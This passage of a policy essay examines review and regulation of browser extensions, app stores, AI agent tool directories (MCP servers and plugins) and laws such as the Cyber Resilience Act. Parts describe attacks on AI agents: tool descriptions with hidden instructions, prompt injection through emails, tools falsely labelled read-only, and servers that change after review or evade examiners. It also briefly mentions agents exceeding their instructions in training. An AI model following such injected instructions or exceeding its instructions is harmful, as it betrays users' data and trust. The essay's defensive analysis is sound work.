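A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a browser, such as ad blocking or grammar checking. It closely resembles an agent's tools because it works inside pages where the user has already logged in. If the office worker installs an extension that tidies the mailbox page, it can read every message on the screen without a password or a token.

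Each extension lists the permissions it requests in a file called a manifest, and the browser warns the user about the broader ones at installation. The warning is hard to act on, because an ad blocker and an extension that steals data may both need to read every page. An extension that requests few permissions can also be malicious. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) describes an attack extension that needed access only to the clipboard, the ChatGPT page and the attacker's server.

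Google reviews extensions before they appear in the Chrome Web Store, which also supplies other browsers built on the same code. After installation, Chrome checks for new versions every few hours and installs them silently, unless a version needs permissions that require a new warning. Automatic updates deliver fixes to people who would never have installed them by hand, but they deliver malicious releases just as efficiently.

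### The Cyberhaven update

Cyberhaven, a security company, makes an extension that stops employees from moving company data where it should not go. According to Cyberhaven, an attacker phished one of its employees on 24 December 2024 and used that person's access to publish a malicious version of the extension. The company's later technical analysis found that the employee had approved a malicious application on Google's genuine OAuth page, so two-factor login did not help. Google reviewed the malicious version of the extension and approved it for its store.

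The malicious code in Cyberhaven's Chrome extension was active from 1:32 on 25 December to 2:50 the next morning, a little over 25 hours, according to TechRadar's *Google Chrome extensions targeted by hackers to steal user passwords*. Only browsers that updated automatically during that time received the code. SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024) reported that the extension had more than 400,000 users. Cyberhaven's own team noticed the attack late on Christmas Day and removed the package within an hour.

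The same campaign had altered more than thirty-five extensions with about 2.6 million users in total, according to Mishcon de Reya's *The rise of malicious browser extensions in identity attacks* (2025). That figure is better read as the number of people who had the extensions than the number who lost data. TechTarget quotes an analysis that found the attackers mainly wanted Facebook advertising accounts. The extensions received the target website's name from the attackers' server, so the package Google reviewed did not have to contain it.

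### Extensions that change hands

An attacker can also buy an extension. QuickLens, which had 7,000 users, let people search their screen with Google Lens. Cyberwarzone's *Chrome extensions turned malicious after ownership transfer* reports that the extension's developer offered it for sale in October 2025 and that a new owner took over on 1 February 2026. The hostile update arrived on 17 February. The extension kept working as before, but the new code removed security instructions that websites send to the browser.

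ShotBird, a smaller extension by the same developer, had a "Featured" badge from Google when it changed hands. Researchers at Annex Security call this "the extension supply chain problem in a nutshell" (The Hacker News, 2026). Google had awarded the badge for the previous owner's work.

Some attackers wait years before turning an extension malicious, and they don't need to buy it from someone else. BGR's *Cyberhackers Just Turned 150 Browser Extensions Into Viruses* describes a group that used automatic updates to turn five popular extensions malicious, reaching more than 300,000 users. Many of the five had been in the stores since as early as 2018. ThaiCERT's *Warning for Chrome and Edge Users* adds that the code shut itself down when somebody opened the browser's developer tools, which is normally an investigator's first step. It also reports that, according to experts, most stores check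 first submissions strictly but not later updates. Google did review Cyberhaven's hostile update, so at least part of the problem in Chrome's case was that the review missed it.

A store could treat a sale as a new submission and pause automatic updates until users accept the new owner. That would help when buyers disclose the sale, but a buyer can also take over the seller's account or the whole company without telling the store.

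### How long harmful extensions stay listed

Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, tracked the Chrome Web Store daily from March 2020 to March 2024 and collected 366,617 extensions in 902,532 versions. They also found the labels Google uses to record why it removed an extension, so they could compare how long different kinds had stayed up. Some of the offending extensions were still listed when the study ended, so they estimated the typical lifetime using survival analysis, which accounts for extensions not yet removed.

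| Google's label | Median time from publication to removal |
|---|---|
| Malware | 282 days |
| Minor policy violation | 443 days |
| Policy violation | 743 days |
| All three | 581 days |

Of the extensions Google removed from its store, only 13% were removed within a month of publication, and 4% within a week. Moreno and colleagues found another 17,021 extensions still in the store that closely resembled ones Google had already removed. Most of these were republished copies, which a search for similar code should find easily.

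But these numbers are less alarming than they look. In the largest groups of rule-breaking extensions, 83% did little more than put a wallpaper on new tabs, and Google didn't ban near-identical wallpaper extensions until 2021, when many were already in the store. The malware label is also unreliable, because Google had applied it to hundreds of wallpaper extensions, and the researchers found no meaningful difference in behaviour between those and the ones it had removed for lesser reasons.

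The study also could not count the extensions Google blocked before listing. Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues (2015), in *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions*, had access to Google's own systems and reported 9,523 malicious extensions in three years, nearly 10% of all submissions. Google removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation, so a crawler that visits once a day would probably never see those. Review was much better at reducing the number of malicious extensions than at limiting how many people the remaining ones harmed. Fewer than 100 got past the first checks, but they reached more than 50 million users.

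*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) reports that almost 350 million users had installed extensions that contained malware, broke the store's rules or had known flaws. The malicious ones stayed in the store for 380 days on average, according to AdGuard's *Google is failing miserably at weeding out bad extensions, new research indicates* (AdGuard makes an ad blocker and is in a dispute with Google). Extensions that developers had neglected stayed longer. Half of those with publicly known vulnerabilities were still listed, and still vulnerable, two years after disclosure, according to *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*

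Removing an extension from one store does not remove it from another. Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026) found 11 extensions that Google had removed for malware but were still in Microsoft's Edge store. The extensions stayed there for another 551 days on average and had almost 134,000 users. Google had already done the hard part, recognising the malware, but nobody had passed on the result.

*A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025) describes attack extensions that its researchers wrote and submitted as a test. One passed Chrome's review and Google published it, though the researchers thought Chrome's review was stricter than Firefox's.

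### What Manifest V3 stopped

A reviewer can judge only the code a developer submits. Under Chrome's older rules, an extension could download and run more code after installation, so a developer could submit harmless code and add the harmful part later. Manifest V3, the current format for Chrome extensions, requires everything an extension executes to be in the package that Google reviews. Google published its first plans for the format in 2018, and by mid-2025 Chrome had stopped running extensions in the old format.

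The ban removed the simplest way to defeat review, and it gives Google clear grounds to remove anyone who tries. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) still uses downloading outside code as one of its warning signs of malware. But the rule covers only code, and an attacker can do a lot with instructions that are not code. The Cyberhaven attackers' list of target websites, for example, was only data. *Fake AI Chrome Extensions Exposed 260,000 Users, Targeting Gmail* (Underhill, 2026) describes 30 fake AI assistants, with 260,000 users between them, that researchers at LayerX found in 2026. Each one displayed a page from the attackers' server in a frame, and the attackers could rewrite that page at any time.

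About 40% of the extensions that Google labelled malware in the study by Moreno and colleagues already used the new format, Manifest V3, so malware can exist under it. Determining whether the format made malware rarer would require knowing how many harmless extensions had moved to it by then.

Critics of Manifest V3 object to another of its changes, which affects ad blockers. An ad blocker used to inspect each request that a page made and decide whether to stop it. Now it gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome does the blocking. This improves security, because a blocker that uses only such rules never has to see the user's traffic. But the rules are limited in number and less flexible, and uBlock Origin, one of the most popular blockers, is available in Chrome only in a reduced version. Extensions can also still watch requests if the user grants permission, as the Electronic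 Frontier Foundation and other critics pointed out, so the change restricts spying less than it restricts ad blocking.

Google earns most of its money from advertising, which made people suspicious of its motives for the security rule. The rule's measured effect on ad blockers seems small so far. In 2025, Karlo Lukic and Lazaros Papadopoulos of Goethe University Frankfurt compared old and new versions of several blockers and found no significant loss in how well they blocked ads and trackers. But Google still gained from part of the rule it made, and developers had no independent body to ask whether that part was necessary.

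### What app reviewers look for

Apple uses automated checks and human reviewers to review every iPhone app and update for safety, performance, business terms, design and legal compliance. In 2024 it rejected about 1.9 million of 7.8 million submissions, or roughly a quarter. More than 400,000 of the rejections were for privacy violations and 43,000 for hidden or undocumented features. Many of the others had little to do with security, since Apple also rejects apps that crash, look unfinished or break its payment rules.

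Google relies more on automation for its Play store and runs thousands of checks on each app. It reported that it blocked 1.75 million apps that broke its rules from being published in 2025, down from 2.36 million in 2024. Neither company's totals show how much its review misses, and Google's number could have fallen because developers submitted fewer bad apps or because its review caught fewer of them.

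Human review is quick. In a 2021 trial, Apple testified that some 500 reviewers handled about 100,000 submissions a week, which is 12 minutes per submission if each reviewer worked forty hours. In that time a reviewer can see that a login screen does not work, but cannot work out what a large program might do next month.

Some harmful apps pass review. In February 2024 Apple removed "LassPass", an imitation of the password manager LastPass, after LastPass warned its customers about it. A year later the security company Kaspersky described SparkCat, malicious code in apps on Apple's App Store and Google Play that searched users' photos for the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. The infected apps on Google Play alone had more than 242,000 downloads.

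The trial arose from a change made after approval. In August 2020 Apple approved a version of the game Fortnite that contained a dormant payment option. Its maker, Epic Games, then switched the option on from its own servers, which let players pay Epic directly without Apple taking a commission. Apple removed the game the same day. Epic was protesting Apple's fees and did not try to hide what it had done, but an attacker could have used the same method.

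### What the agent directories check

OpenAI has accepted outside submissions for ChatGPT since 17 December 2025 (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). It now calls its listings "plugins", and Anthropic calls the MCP servers in its directory "connectors". Microsoft certifies servers for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software. The three companies' rules differ more than users would expect from the similar-looking directory pages.

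| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft 365 Copilot, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Person or business that OpenAI has verified | Anyone with a paid Claude plan, subject to organisation rules | Business that Microsoft has verified and that controls the server |
| Proof of domain | Required | Not required | Required |
| Tests | Automated scans; the developer supplies a test login, five tasks that should work and three that should not | Automatic scan for a "Community" listing; a reviewer tries every tool for a "Verified" one | Automated validation, a manual test of every tool, and attempts to provoke unsafe behaviour |
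| New or altered tools | Held until they pass automated checks | Live when the developer deploys them | The developer must resubmit new tools and significant changes |
| Removal | At any time, without notice | At any time, for any reason | "Corrective action" if monitoring finds a problem |
| Appeal | By replying to the decision email | None in the directory terms | None in the certification guide |

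The OpenAI column comes from OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* and *Remote MCP server review requirements*, and the last column comes from Microsoft's certification guide.

Anthropic labels a connector "Verified" when its staff have tried the tools and found that they work and comply with its policy, but it warns that the label "isn't a security audit". A Community connector has passed only the automatic scan. Claude reminds users before they connect one that nobody has reviewed it in depth, but once connected it has the same access as any other connector. Developers do not apply for Verified status. An automatic assessment picks the connectors that look most useful, so staff review those with the most users, which is sensible given how much harm the few popular extensions did in Chrome.

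All three companies can reject a poisoned tool description before any user's assistant reads it, which the MCP specification cannot do. Anthropic rejects descriptions that contain hidden instructions, tell Claude to call tools the user did not ask for, or send it elsewhere to fetch instructions. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* similarly forbid text that seeks secrets, conceals behaviour or steers the model away from a rival's tools. Review before listing cannot catch an instruction injected into content that arrives later, such as a landlord's email.

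The companies also try to stop developers from hiding one tool inside another. Anthropic rejects a single tool that can both read and change data. OpenAI rejects a general-purpose tool that could run operations the developer never listed. Both rules let the reviewer see each action the model may later take, much as Manifest V3's ban on downloaded code let reviewers see the code an extension would run.

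Labels matter because the host acts on them. Claude can run a tool labeled read-only without asking the user each time, but it always asks before running one labeled destructive. A dishonest developer therefore has a reason to label `send_mail` as read-only. Under MCP, clients are not supposed to trust labels from an untrusted server, so a host that relies on them needs to check them first. Anthropic's help pages attribute 30% of rejections to missing labels, but checking that a label is present doesn't show whether it is accurate. Someone has to run the tool to find that out, and for Community connectors Anthropic mostly takes the developer's word. It asks developers to confirm that they have tried every tool themselves.

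The lack of a domain check is harder to defend. Under Anthropic's criteria, a server's domain should match the service, but Anthropic leaves checking this to the open MCP Registry. A check would take the developer a few minutes and make it much harder for a stranger to pose as the mail company.

### Why a reviewed server can change without an upload

A phone app or an extension arrives as a package, so the store has a copy of what it approved. For a remote MCP server, the developer submits a web address. Suppose OpenAI lists the mail company's server:

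1. OpenAI connects to the address and stores each tool's name, description and input schema. The code stays on the mail company's machines.
2. The company later adds `send_mail`. OpenAI's daily scan finds the tool and keeps it from users until it passes the automated checks.
3. The company rewrites the description of `search_mail`. Users keep the old description until the new one passes.
4. The company changes its code so that `read_message` sends a copy of each email to an advertiser. The tool looks exactly the same, so the scan finds nothing to compare.

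OpenAI acknowledges the limit in its developer instructions, writing that it keeps "the definition, not a copy of your server implementation". It also warns that changes to a server take effect before any scan. The server's origin, meaning its host name and connection details, is the one thing a developer cannot change quietly, because moving to another origin requires a new plugin and a new review.

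Anthropic checks software in its directory less after listing, and its rules differ for plugins and connectors. If a developer updates a plugin, whose files Anthropic can read, the directory scans the new version before publishing it. If a developer changes a connector's tools, the change goes live from the developer's own server, and Anthropic doesn't ask for resubmission. Anthropic's directory policy provides for "ongoing reviews" but doesn't specify how often they will happen.

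Microsoft has taken different approaches in Windows and Copilot. Its *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) set out rules for servers in the Windows 11 registry, including signed code, declared privileges and tool definitions that cannot change while the server runs. Under Microsoft's Windows documentation, a server can run in the default mode only if its declared details match what it returns in use. Copilot agents used to have tool lists that were fixed at publication, and any change meant publishing the agent again. Microsoft's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors* announced that agents would instead read the current list from the server, with the change due to finish by July 2026. Microsoft screens new and altered tools before activating them. With the new system, users get improvements sooner, but an administrator who opens an agent's details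 no longer finds a fixed list of what it can do.

Windows can go further with local servers because it controls the machine they run on. It runs packaged servers under a separate account that can't access the user's files unless the user grants permission. In the preview version, though, Microsoft says that this permission belongs to the host application, so once the office worker lets one server read a folder, every server that the same assistant uses can read it too.

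Directories could test remote servers repeatedly as well as scanning them. A reviewer who signs in with the developer's test account is easy to recognise, and attackers do look for examiners, as the extensions that shut down when they detected developer tools show. Directories could instead open ordinary accounts, use them at irregular times and compare the server's answers. This would catch a server that starts adding instructions to its results, but not one that silently copies data. Specialised hardware can sign a record of the code it has loaded, which would let an outsider verify that a server still runs the version somebody inspected. None of the three companies asks for this in its listing rules.

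Fixed definitions can also delay improvements. In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, Jonathan put off small improvements for fear of waiting another 90 days for approval. A later reply said that publication had become much faster. OpenAI's present system allows tool changes without a new submission. Unless a directory handles repairs separately, a three-month wait to correct an interface will also apply to security fixes.

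### The case against a gatekeeper

A company that controls which products reach its users can charge for access. Apple has taken up to 30% of digital sales in iPhone apps, and 15% from many smaller developers. For years it also stopped apps from telling users they could pay less elsewhere. In March 2024, after a complaint from Spotify, the European Commission fined Apple more than €1.8 billion for imposing this restriction on music services.

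In the United States, Epic lost most of its case against Apple in 2021, but the court ordered Apple to let developers link to other ways to pay. Apple then charged 27% on purchases made through those links. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt for wilfully breaking the order. An appeals court upheld that finding in December 2025 but did not rule out Apple charging some fee. In Epic's case against Google, a jury found in 2023 that Google had an illegal monopoly over Android app distribution. A British tribunal ruled in October 2025 that Apple had abused its position and overcharged customers.

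Apple's review has also delayed bug fixes, which a security check should speed up. In June 2020, Apple approved an email app called Hey, then refused updates that fixed bugs because new users could not buy a subscription inside the app. After a public dispute, Apple promised to stop delaying bug fixes over most rule violations and to let developers challenge the rules themselves.

The European Union responded with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), whose main duties have applied since March 2024. The Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper if it controls an important route between businesses and users. It presumes that a company does so if the company has either €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A gatekeeper must not rank its own products above rivals',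 must let users install apps and app stores from elsewhere, and must offer fair conditions of access to its app store. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could direct customers to offers outside the App Store. Apple appealed.

Agent directories are younger and so far gentler. Inclusion in Claude's directory is free, and Anthropic promises that it always will be. But some of OpenAI's rules would look familiar to anyone who has sold an iPhone app. Plugins may sell only physical goods. They may explain that a feature needs a better subscription, but they may not link to the page where the user could buy one. They should also offer something that ChatGPT does not already do. Suppose the mail company builds a tool that sorts messages by urgency, and OpenAI later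 adds a sorting feature of its own. OpenAI could then refuse the company's next version without mentioning competition. (The limit on digital sales may partly reflect the fact that ChatGPT is itself an app in Apple's and Google's stores.)

Rejections can also be unclear. In *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, a developer complains that OpenAI's rejections did not identify the tool at fault. One complaint doesn't show how common this is, but OpenAI reserves the right to remove any plugin for any reason. Anthropic has the same right under its terms, owes the developer no compensation, and can change the terms without notice.

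Even a good security rule can shut out legitimate developers. OpenAI does not approve plugins that mainly act as unofficial connectors to somebody else's service, and Microsoft requires publishers to own or control the server. Under a rule like that, a directory would have rejected the impostor that copied Postmark users' emails. But the rule also lets Postmark stop its customers from using an independent developer's better tool by declining to cooperate.

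The DMA already covers app stores and virtual assistants, so a large assistant's directory could come under it without a new law if the Commission designated the company that runs the directory. Until then, a developer whose connector is removed from the directory has a contract that mostly protects that company.

### What only a gatekeeper can do

The evidence from phones still favours review before listing. Platon Kotzias and colleagues examined app installations on 12 million Android devices in 2019. The Play store was the source of 67% of unwanted apps, a category that includes aggressive advertising as well as malware, but only because it supplied 87% of all apps. About 0.6% of installations from Play were unwanted, compared with 3.2% from other app markets. People who use other markets may take more risks, so review probably does not explain the whole difference.

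The maker of an assistant could also cut off a malicious remote MCP server for all of the assistant's users within minutes, because the server is useless to an attacker once the assistant stops calling it. npm, by contrast, cannot reach copies of a package that users have already installed. Chrome can disable malicious extensions after people have installed them, using Google's removal labels. No court or regulator could act as fast, and an employer could protect only its own staff.

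This power is worth little if it covers only the directory. Claude users can add any server by its address as a custom connector, which limits Anthropic's control over developers but also lets people keep using a server that has been expelled. Existing connections can outlast a listing too. When a provider changes the address in its listing, Anthropic keeps older connections working and shows them as custom ones. A sensible policy would let users add servers that a directory has refused for commercial reasons, but would block servers the company has found to be malicious, both in the directory and as custom connectors.

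Employers already review agents before listing them, on a small scale. Microsoft's *Submit agent to the Agent Store from Agent Builder* (2026) describes a process in which a company's administrators must approve an agent built by staff, and each later update, before colleagues can install it. An employee who disagrees with a refusal can at least ask the administrator who made the decision.

Apple's practice in Europe shows that a gatekeeper can separate safety checks from commercial rules when the law requires it. The DMA allows a gatekeeper to take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its devices. Apple uses this allowance to check apps from rival marketplaces for malware and similar threats, a process it calls notarisation, without applying all of its own store's content and business rules. In February 2025 it notarised Hot Tub, a pornography app that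 its own store would have refused.

Agent directories could separate security refusals from commercial ones in the same way, before anyone forces them to. A refusal on security grounds would name the tool and the rule it broke, and someone other than the original reviewer would hear the appeal. Directories would remove malware first and explain afterwards. A refusal on commercial grounds would affect only the directory listing. These changes would not weaken the review, and developers who trusted the process would have less reason to steer users towards unreviewed servers.

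The companies could also tell one another what they remove. A message from Google would have been enough for Microsoft to catch the 11 extensions that stayed in its store for a year and a half, even without a better scanner. For agents, a notice could name the server and the reason for its removal, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could each check it and act on it. The notice could identify many servers by the domain-linked names they already have in the MCP Registry.

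## What should governments require?

The companies that run agent directories can choose whether to share their removal notices, and the mail company can choose whether to repair its login. A government can push them in four ways. It can convene companies and standards bodies to agree on rules, publish voluntary guidance, refuse to buy software that lacks certain protections, or pass a law that binds everyone who sells in its market. For agent protocols, the United States has mostly relied on the first two. The European Union has a law that covers a good deal of agent software but doesn't name any agent protocol.

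### What NIST has published

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: to help industry write agent standards and keep the United States in the lead at international bodies, to support community-maintained open protocols, and to advance research on agent security and identity. The guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The National Science Foundation also funds security work on open-source projects, including agent protocols, and that money could help maintainers more directly than another guideline.

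In January, NIST (2026) asked the public for evidence on securing agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counted more than 80 substantive replies. Most respondents wanted NIST to extend its existing security frameworks instead of creating a new one. They broadly agreed that prompt injection through outside content was the biggest threat, and several, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, wanted at least one fixed check outside the model. Many of the respondents sell such checks, but the research they cited supports using them, since some attacks got past the models' own defences more than 90% of the time.

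NIST's other consultation was about identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how an agent should prove that it may take a particular action, how to tie that action to the person who authorised it, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. They listed MCP and OAuth among the standards they might use. They plan to produce a practice guide, a worked example that NIST builds in its laboratory from products already on sale. It would cover only agents that a company runs for itself. The office worker's employer could use the guide, but it would do little to help the mail company decide whether to admit a stranger's agent.

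The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August, presents some of what the agency learned. It describes people giving their own passwords to agents, and developers giving agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who copies them. It also warns that an agent that keeps asking for permission trains its user to click "allow" without reading. Legislators should take that warning seriously before requiring human approval for every tool call.

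A second post, on design principles, followed in October (Booth, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, 2026). By mid-November NIST had also released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's own page, still described the project as "potential" and asked for more comments. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which President Trump ordered federal agencies to write instead of "AI" in September, as Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports.)

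One commercial site, Meta Intelligence (2026), said NIST would release an "AI Agent Interoperability Profile" in the last quarter of 2026 that would build on MCP and A2A. NIST's launch announcement and initiative page don't list such a profile, and neither does the identity project's page as of mid-November. Developers shouldn't plan around the profile until NIST announces it.

The agency has moved faster on a related subject. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents exceed their instructions during training or testing. (CISA is the US civilian cybersecurity agency.) Its definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it would not cover an assistant that forwards mail because of a prompt injection.

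### How voluntary guidance gains force

Suppose a thief uses a stolen token to read a customer's mail, and the customer sues the mail company for negligence. The court has to decide whether the company took reasonable care. If a NIST guide recommends tokens that expire within an hour and the company's lasted a year, the customer's lawyer can use the guide as a standard to judge the company against. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect a published NIST standard to be used this way, and expect insurers and government buyers to copy it into their own conditions. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises financial institutions to take part early because the standards may later influence purchasing requirements and supervisors' decisions.

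Government purchasing rules can give suppliers a financial reason to improve security without a new law. In the earlier made-up example, repairing the login cost the mail company $3,000 and saved it only $1,000, so it had no reason to act. If government agencies bought only from suppliers that had made the repair, and their business would bring in more than $2,000 of profit, the company would make it. Its other customers would be safer too, provided it ran the same version of the server for everyone instead of keeping a separate government edition.

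Officials already make such threats to cloud vendors. In July 2026 Pete Waterman, director of FedRAMP, told vendors that are slow to patch to stay out of government, according to a headline alongside Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). FedRAMP approves cloud services for US agencies. But a supplier with no public-sector customers can ignore rules that rely on purchasing power. The US orders on HTTPS and DNSSEC, for example, bound only federal agencies.

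A purchasing rule can safely be specific, because the buyer can change it in the next contract. An agency could require an authorization server to refuse the faulty login requests that Zhou and colleagues sent in their study, and could send those requests itself before signing.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act asks

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software that connects to a device or network and is supplied in the course of business. Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, the person or company that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, even for free. Open-source foundations lobbied hard about how the law would treat them, and the final text has a separate category for an "open-source software steward". A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial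 use, and keeps it viable, without being its manufacturer.

| | Manufacturer | Open-source software steward |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Assess the risks; ship with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities | Keep a documented policy that encourages secure development |
| After release | Fix vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years | Encourage developers to handle vulnerabilities well; cooperate with the authorities |
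| Reporting | Tell the authorities about vulnerabilities under attack and severe incidents | The same, as far as the steward is involved |
| Maximum fine for the most serious breaches | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

The European Commission calls the regime for stewards "light-touch", which is accurate because it carries no fines. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a vulnerability, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available (noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Almost everything else in the Act applies from 11 December 2027. It is less clear when stewards must start reporting, because the article that requires them to report takes effect in December 2027, while the Act's preamble gives September 2026 for reporting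 in general.

Most software companies can assess their own products. Identity management systems are in a stricter class, so a company that sells authorization-server software may need an outside assessor unless it follows a recognised European standard. The stricter rule seems sensible, given how many authorization servers failed in the tests of MCP logins.

### A foundation, a company and a volunteer

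A specification is a document, so the Act does not regulate what MCP marks MUST or SHOULD. But the SDKs are software. Nobody sells them, but companies build them into products they sell, and the organisation that hosts such code probably counts as a steward. It would need a written security policy and a process for handling vulnerabilities. If these duties had applied when OX Security asked for a safer way to launch local servers, the host would have had to handle the report properly, but it could still have refused the request.

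The Act puts more pressure on the companies that use the SDK. A manufacturer must exercise due diligence over the components it builds into its products, including free ones. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the maintainers, fix its own product and, where appropriate, share the fix with them. From December 2027, companies selling products in Europe that inherited the launch behaviour OX complained about will have a legal reason to want a safer default.

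What the mail company must do depends largely on where its server runs. Suppose it offers customers a free package that runs on their laptops and connects to their paid mail accounts. The package supports a paid service, so the company is a manufacturer. The part of the system that runs in its own data centre counts too, because the company built it and the package can't work without it.

If the company instead offers only a remote server at a web address, it no longer supplies any software to the customer. The assistant on the laptop is a product, but the mail server is not part of it because the assistant's maker did not design the server. The remote server may therefore fall outside the Act, even if it runs the same code as the package. Data protection law still requires the company to protect personal data, and another EU law, NIS2, covers the security of cloud providers that are medium-sized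 or larger. Neither requires a small company to meet the Act's product requirements. This gap is unfortunate because remote servers are also the hardest for registries and directories to check.

The Act also addresses change after approval. If the mail company adds a `send_mail` tool to a package that could only read, and its first risk assessment did not foresee this, the update may count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment of the product. This duty also covers changes that clients cannot see and a fingerprint of the tool description would miss, but it relies on the company to recognise and admit what it has changed.

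A volunteer who publishes a mail server on npm and earns nothing from it has no duties under the Act. Accepting donations does not change this unless the volunteer intends to profit from them. The volunteer would become a manufacturer by charging more than cost for technical support, or by requiring users to provide personal data for unrelated purposes. npm does not become a distributor merely by hosting the package. If a company builds the volunteer's code into its own product, the company takes on the duties, which is fair because it earns the money. If the office worker installs the package directly, no one has any duties to the worker under the Act.

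### Where the law is unsettled

On 27 July 2026 the European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects the authorities to consult it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), and a suitable case may take years to reach it. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) lists open-source projects and remote processing among the areas that companies had found unclear before the guidance, and MCP involves both.

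It is unclear who MCP's steward would be. A Linux Foundation company hosts the project, but Anthropic employs both lead maintainers, and under the Act's preamble, steering a project's development counts as a form of support. In *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, Rybczynska (2025) notes that the role is new and raises many questions about what it involves. OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's security project, reminds developers that some projects don't need a steward.

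Prompt injection is a harder problem because every assistant built on a current language model is susceptible to it to some degree. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. Read literally, its ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities could keep all of these assistants off the market, which legislators can hardly have intended. But the ban depends on each manufacturer's risk assessment, which leaves room for a more practical reading. A regulator could ask whether the manufacturer limited what a successful attack can do, for example by giving the assistant read-only access unless the user asks for more.

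The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which may include those that screen job applicants, to have a written agreement with any company that supplies tools for the system. Most free and open-source tools are exempt. This works when a company picks its suppliers in advance, but it is hard to see how it would work for an agent that finds a new server in the middle of a task. The Product Compliance Institute notes that the Commission may issue guidance on how the two Acts fit together.

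### The case for and against a mandate

The economic case for a mandate is that the mail company's repair is worth more than it costs, but most of the benefit goes to the company's users. Customers might force the company to make the repair if they could tell a safe server from an unsafe one, but mostly they can't. The Act's preamble lists this as one of the two main problems the law should solve, along with manufacturers leaving vulnerabilities unpatched.

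By the same reasoning, a mandate can do harm. If the repair cost $6,000 and prevented only $5,000 of losses, requiring it would waste $1,000, and a regulator will seldom know either figure. Governments also have to enforce a mandate. The company saves $2,000 by ignoring the rule, so if the authorities catch one offender in twenty, the fine has to exceed $40,000 to make obeying cheaper. Many of the failures that matter most in MCP, such as a server that keeps no log, can't be seen from outside, so the chance of being caught may be much lower than one in twenty.

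Legislators could get more from a narrower rule that requires only the few companies whose assistants most people use to check signatures on tool descriptions. Signing achieves little until most assistants check the signatures, so this rule would give thousands of server developers a reason to sign. Inspecting a handful of assistants is also a much smaller job than inspecting every server.

The usual objection to government requirements is that they take too long. The Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, and the Act's main duties will start more than five years later. MCP appeared the month after the Act's adoption and has already been through five versions. Even voluntary guidance can be slow. Phipps, a critic quoted on longform.social, says that NIST took about two years over its AI risk framework while generative AI arrived and spread, and that it is now responding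 to agents with "more listening sessions". That is harsh but close to the truth, since the identity project was still collecting comments nine months after the launch. However, the Act does apply to MCP packages, which its drafters had never heard of, because it sets out what a product has to achieve and leaves the method open.

Security rules also burden people with no compliance department. If the paperwork cost $20,000 a year, it would take 0.02% of revenue from a company with sales of $100 million, but 20% from a developer with sales of $100,000. ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could lock out small ones. When the Commission first proposed the Act, open-source groups predicted a "chilling effect" on development (Wikipedia's *Cyber Resilience Act*). The final text addresses much of that complaint by exempting unpaid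 work. It does less for a small developer who sells one server, who gets some relief on fines but has the same basic duties as a large software company.

### Requiring an outcome or naming a protocol

A legislator who wants safe logins could require companies either to prevent strangers from using a login code meant for somebody else or to follow the authorization section of MCP. The second rule is easier to test, and a small company would know exactly what to build. The first leaves companies and inspectors arguing over what is good enough.

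MCP's history shows the danger of writing a protocol's recommendations into law. In the summer of 2025 the specification still recommended open registration, which the maintainers have since deprecated. If a law had adopted MCP's recommendations that summer, it could have obliged companies to keep the weakness until the legislature met again. Governments took a similar risk when they required OSI for their networks, and they had to abandon the requirement.

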